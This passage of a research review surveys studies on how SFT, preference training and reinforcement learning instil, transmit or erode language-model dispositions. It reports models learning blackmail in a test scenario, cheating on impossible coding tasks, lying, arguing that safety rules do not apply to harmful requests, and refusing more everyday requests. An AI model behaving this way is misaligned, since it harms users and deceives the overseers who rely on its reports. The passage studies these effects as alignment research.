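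Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored the three stages. They agreed only moderately with independent human raters on this measure, but a fall of 38 percentage points is too large for scoring errors alone to explain. Ariel and Laban also found less displacement of practical help in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 than in its base version. That comparison covers all of Qwen's post-training, so it can't confirm which stage was responsible, and they make no causal claim beyond OLMo-2.

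In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) changed a model's dispositions by rewarding fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They had a language model write conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for a good response to each. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the trait being tested. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

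On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of honesty, safety, cheating and health advice. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of these, and the trained model was significantly worse on three others. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

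The trained model also refused more often than the baseline. It refused 23.9% of prompts across the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But on prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

This experiment used scores for single responses rather than preference pairs, although RLHF also ends up training the model on scores. The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning, not SFT on good answers to the same conversations. The results therefore show that rewards can change dispositions that earlier training left weak, but they don't show whether SFT would have changed them too.

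### Do the pairs differ in the trait?

One explanation for these conflicting results is that preference training can change only the traits on which the two answers in a pair differ, since comparing them cancels whatever they share. If both answers take the same view of immigration but one is better written, training on the pair teaches the model writing style.

According to *Value Drifts*, preference training changed opinions so little because the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. To test this explanation, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained models with the supportive answers marked as chosen and, in a separate run, with the opposing answers marked as chosen.

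DPO now had a large effect. When the supportive answers were labelled as preferred, it raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 0.53, more than SFT on WildChat had raised its neutrality. When the labels were reversed, the model moved towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance. SimPO raised support by only 0.15, and PPO changed it by at most 0.02 in either direction.

A direct test with DPO supports the explanation, but the PPO result shows that a difference between the answers is not always enough to shift a model's stances. The researchers attribute PPO's lack of effect to its KL penalty, and stances did move further when they reduced β. With DPO, they report that a smaller β instead kept the model closer to where it started, even though the formula for the best margin allows a larger shift when β is smaller. But each DPO step is also proportional to β, so a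 model trained with a small β may stop well short of that margin.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the pairs keep differing in one trait. They trained models to show a trait such as superstitious optimism or flattery, then trained them on their own answers over many cycles. In the DPO version, the chosen answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, which had not been trained to show the trait. The optimism grew from cycle to cycle in most runs, and some models ended up at an extreme. As in the delta learning experiment with bold headings, the pairs trained the model towards more of the trait without setting a level at which to stop.

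SFT on a model's own answers mostly preserved a trait or let it fade. It sometimes strengthened the trait, but small changes in the setup could reverse this. In one setting, optimism grew when the researchers had used 24 examples to instil it, but nearly vanished by the sixth cycle when they had used 26. When SFT did strengthen a trait, the text usually got worse. One model trained to be optimistic ended up writing little but strings of lucky emojis. Sentences also became much shorter in the DPO runs, though most of those models stayed fairly coherent.

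This difference between SFT and DPO is partly due to the experiment's design. Each SFT cycle restarted from the original model and used only the previous model's answers, whereas each DPO cycle continued training the previous model. When the researchers restarted DPO from the original model each time, the growth mostly disappeared. Training on pairs that differ in a trait can therefore strengthen that trait, but the growth seen here also required training the same model repeatedly.

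We don't know whether this explains OLMo-2's improvement. It would if the chosen answers in its preference data tended to contain more practical help than the rejected ones. That seems likely, but Ariel and Laban compared finished models and did not test what in the data caused the change.

### Removing a leaning the model already has

The effect of preference training also depends on the model's starting point. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA. They kept the questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They built eleven training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A model's agreement score is the share of its answers that match one group's majority, excluding answers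 that match neither majority. A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither group.

The researchers used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy again on every one of the eleven mixtures.

A second round of SFT could remove any of these leanings. All eleven copies crossed 0.5 when the new mixture contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. By contrast, DPO on a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started. DPO brought a strongly partisan copy back to 0.5 only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other side, and stronger leanings required larger majorities.

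The earlier derivation for mixed labels predicts this difference, because evenly split comparisons leave the reference model's odds unchanged, whereas SFT moves the model towards the proportions in its data. With a β of 0.5, a model that gives one of two answers 90% of the time would return to an even split only if 75% of the labels favoured the other answer. For a model that starts at 99%, the figure would be 91%. These figures are for two answers to a single question, but an agreement score covers many questions, so they illustrate the pattern without predicting the exact mixtures.

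However, the derivation doesn't explain why SFT overshot the training mixture. It implies that SFT on a mixture with 70% Democratic answers should produce a model that gives those answers 70% of the time, but in the experiment both SFT and DPO exceeded the mixture's proportion. Counting only the most likely answers could produce this effect, since a model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 on every question would score 1, but Liu and colleagues found amplification even when they used the full probabilities. It also appeared on the training examples, so it wasn't limited to new wordings. Training the models to reason before answering brought their scores close to the mixture.

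GRPO amplified imbalances least when it was the final stage, but it was also less reliable at removing a leaning. For some starting models, no mixture brought the score back to 0.5. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO gets little training signal when most of its samples give the same answer. A strongly partisan model will rarely sample the other side's answer, so the weak signal may also explain why its leaning was hard to remove.

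A model that switched to a leaning differs from one that always had it. Liu and colleagues tried to reverse their trained models' leanings with five interventions, two of which changed the model's parameters. One scaled back the parameter changes from the final stage of training, and the other fine-tuned the model on the other group's answers. For models trained in two stages, the table shows how often each of these two interventions changed an answer that had matched the model's favoured group to the other group's answer.

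| Leaning after first stage | Leaning after last stage | Last stage scaled back | Fine-tuned on opposing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Republican | Democratic | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Democratic | Republican | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The results of scaling back are unsurprising, since removing a later change tends to restore what was there before. The fine-tuning results are more informative because they suggest that the earlier leaning left something behind that made it easier to bring back. The gap was wider in models with three stages of training, where the rate was 0.83 for those that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 0.28 for those that had been Democratic throughout. A test of the final model's opinions would not reveal this difference.

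### Who wrote the SFT targets?

Another possible reason SFT sometimes appears to set dispositions is that it copies them from a model that already has them. Developers now take many SFT targets from other models, most of which have been through preference training or reinforcement learning. If those stages gave a model a disposition, training on its answers may pass that disposition on to the new model. WildChat is a likely example, since its answers come largely from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. *Value Drifts* attributes the neutral stances that models learn from WildChat to GPT-3.5's tendency to answer neutrally or refuse.

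The Google DeepMind team took up this question because deleting the SFT answers that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait from Gemini. They had expected deletion to work because SFT seemed to determine so much of the model's behaviour.

The researchers studied three behaviours that Gemini sometimes showed: distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, doubt that the year was really 2026, and blackmail in a test scenario that the researchers themselves call highly contrived. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, each time with answers from a different source. One set of answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, others came from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and another was the original Olmo set, which two further models had written.

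Gemini 3 Flash learned to blackmail and to doubt the date from answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Answers to the same prompts from the other sources did not preserve these traits. The third trait, distress, became less common with the Olmo prompts whatever the source of the answers, so it seemed to depend on something in Gemini's own SFT prompts or the answers to them.

The researchers then looked for the answers that caused the two traits. For about 7% of the prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and about 5% led to role-play. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's, the model stopped doubting the date. Replacing the role-play answers stopped the blackmail. But when they dropped those prompts from the data instead, both traits remained almost as common as before.

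Deleting bad demonstrations before SFT is probably less reliable than replacing them. A replacement answer teaches a different behaviour, whereas deletion leaves the model with no example of what to do instead, and it seems to learn that from the teacher's other answers. If a trainer removed every invented name from the SFT data for the clock question, the same teacher's other answers might still teach the model to guess. Replacing those names with admissions of ignorance should work better.

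The team has not identified what in the remaining answers passes on the trait. It may be mild examples that a filter misses, or the model may infer from the answers as a whole what sort of assistant would write them and adopt that assistant's other habits. Gemini's answers to just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all involving refusals of potentially harmful requests, were enough to make blackmail more common.

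Liu and colleagues found that political leanings can also spread through unrelated data. They had partisan versions of Llama-3.1-8B answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard benchmarks, which covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics and didn't ask for opinions. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, models trained on answers from the version that favoured one group agreed with that group more than models trained on the opposing version's answers did. This held even when the smaller model came from a different model family, and even when the training data were worked solutions to mathematics problems.

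These experiments establish that the source of the target answers matters, but they don't fully test the explanation. Google DeepMind did not compare answers from a teacher before and after its own preference training. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned its traits from SFT on an earlier model's answers, which would leave open which stage first created them. Liu and colleagues compared different teachers and found that the leanings passed to students whether the teacher had received SFT alone or DPO and GRPO as well. SFT can evidently transmit a disposition regardless of how the teacher acquired it. How much this contributed to the original Gemini result is unknown, because the follow-up used Olmo's prompts, not Gemini's.

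### Do the later rewards bear on the trait?

Later training may also leave a disposition alone because nothing in it rewards a change. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of for the fifteen traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Training on conversations about honesty or caution therefore achieved little unless the reward depended on those traits.

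This could explain why Gemini's later training had so little effect on its safety scores. If most of the rewards were for other things, such as correct code, they would not train the model to respond differently to harmful requests. Google DeepMind did not test this explanation, and nobody outside the company can check it because they don't know what Gemini's later training stages reward.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the rewarded traits would last by instructing the models at the start of a conversation to give bad medical advice. The average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the baseline, but only from 0.455 to 0.336 for the model rewarded for good traits. Instructions to be a careful medical adviser helped both models about equally, so rewarding good traits had not made the model harder to steer in general.

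In a further test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08 in the model rewarded for good traits and by 0.36 in a comparison model. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

The fine-tuning test used target answers to push against the trait, whereas Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used rewards. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a short list of rules: avoid helping with serious harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, favour America and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two rules were useful because the original model had no such preferences, so any change must have come from the training. The researchers trained the model on synthetic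 documents about the rules, then used SFT, then reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the rules. Developers call this kind of process character training.

In one later experiment, the model earned a reward for breaking a rule by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while it still had to refuse the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, up from 8%. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and by 120 steps they had nearly caught up with the original. Rewarding the model for following the rules on some of the other prompts in the same run slowed the change further, but the rate was still 65%.

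Character training made more difference to how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because the weapon was only a small one. The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers after training with the same rewards. The character-trained models retained the rule against harm, but it no longer determined what they did.

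In the other experiment, the models trained on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. The researchers devoted about a quarter of the training to questions about the rules, including questions about gaming a measure of success. These questions did not reduce cheating, perhaps because they were single exchanges and the programming tasks took many steps.

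More of the character training survived in behaviour other than the kind that earned the reward. On written tasks unlike the programming ones, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. After the experiment with harmful requests, they told hardly any more lies than before, while the original model lied more. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found character training durable because the later rewards in those studies did not favour the opposite behaviour.

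The experiments support this explanation, but they used only one fairly small model and one run of character training for each version of the rules. The rewards for breaking the rules were also deliberately artificial. The character training combined SFT with reinforcement learning, so the partial survival of its effects can't be attributed to either method alone.

The preference for America often weakened during later reinforcement learning, even when the rewards did not discourage it and even when the model was still earning rewards for following the rules. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived the same training. Rewards that favour the opposite behaviour can clearly override a disposition, but a disposition can also fade without them. Nobody has yet explained why one arbitrary preference lasts longer than another.
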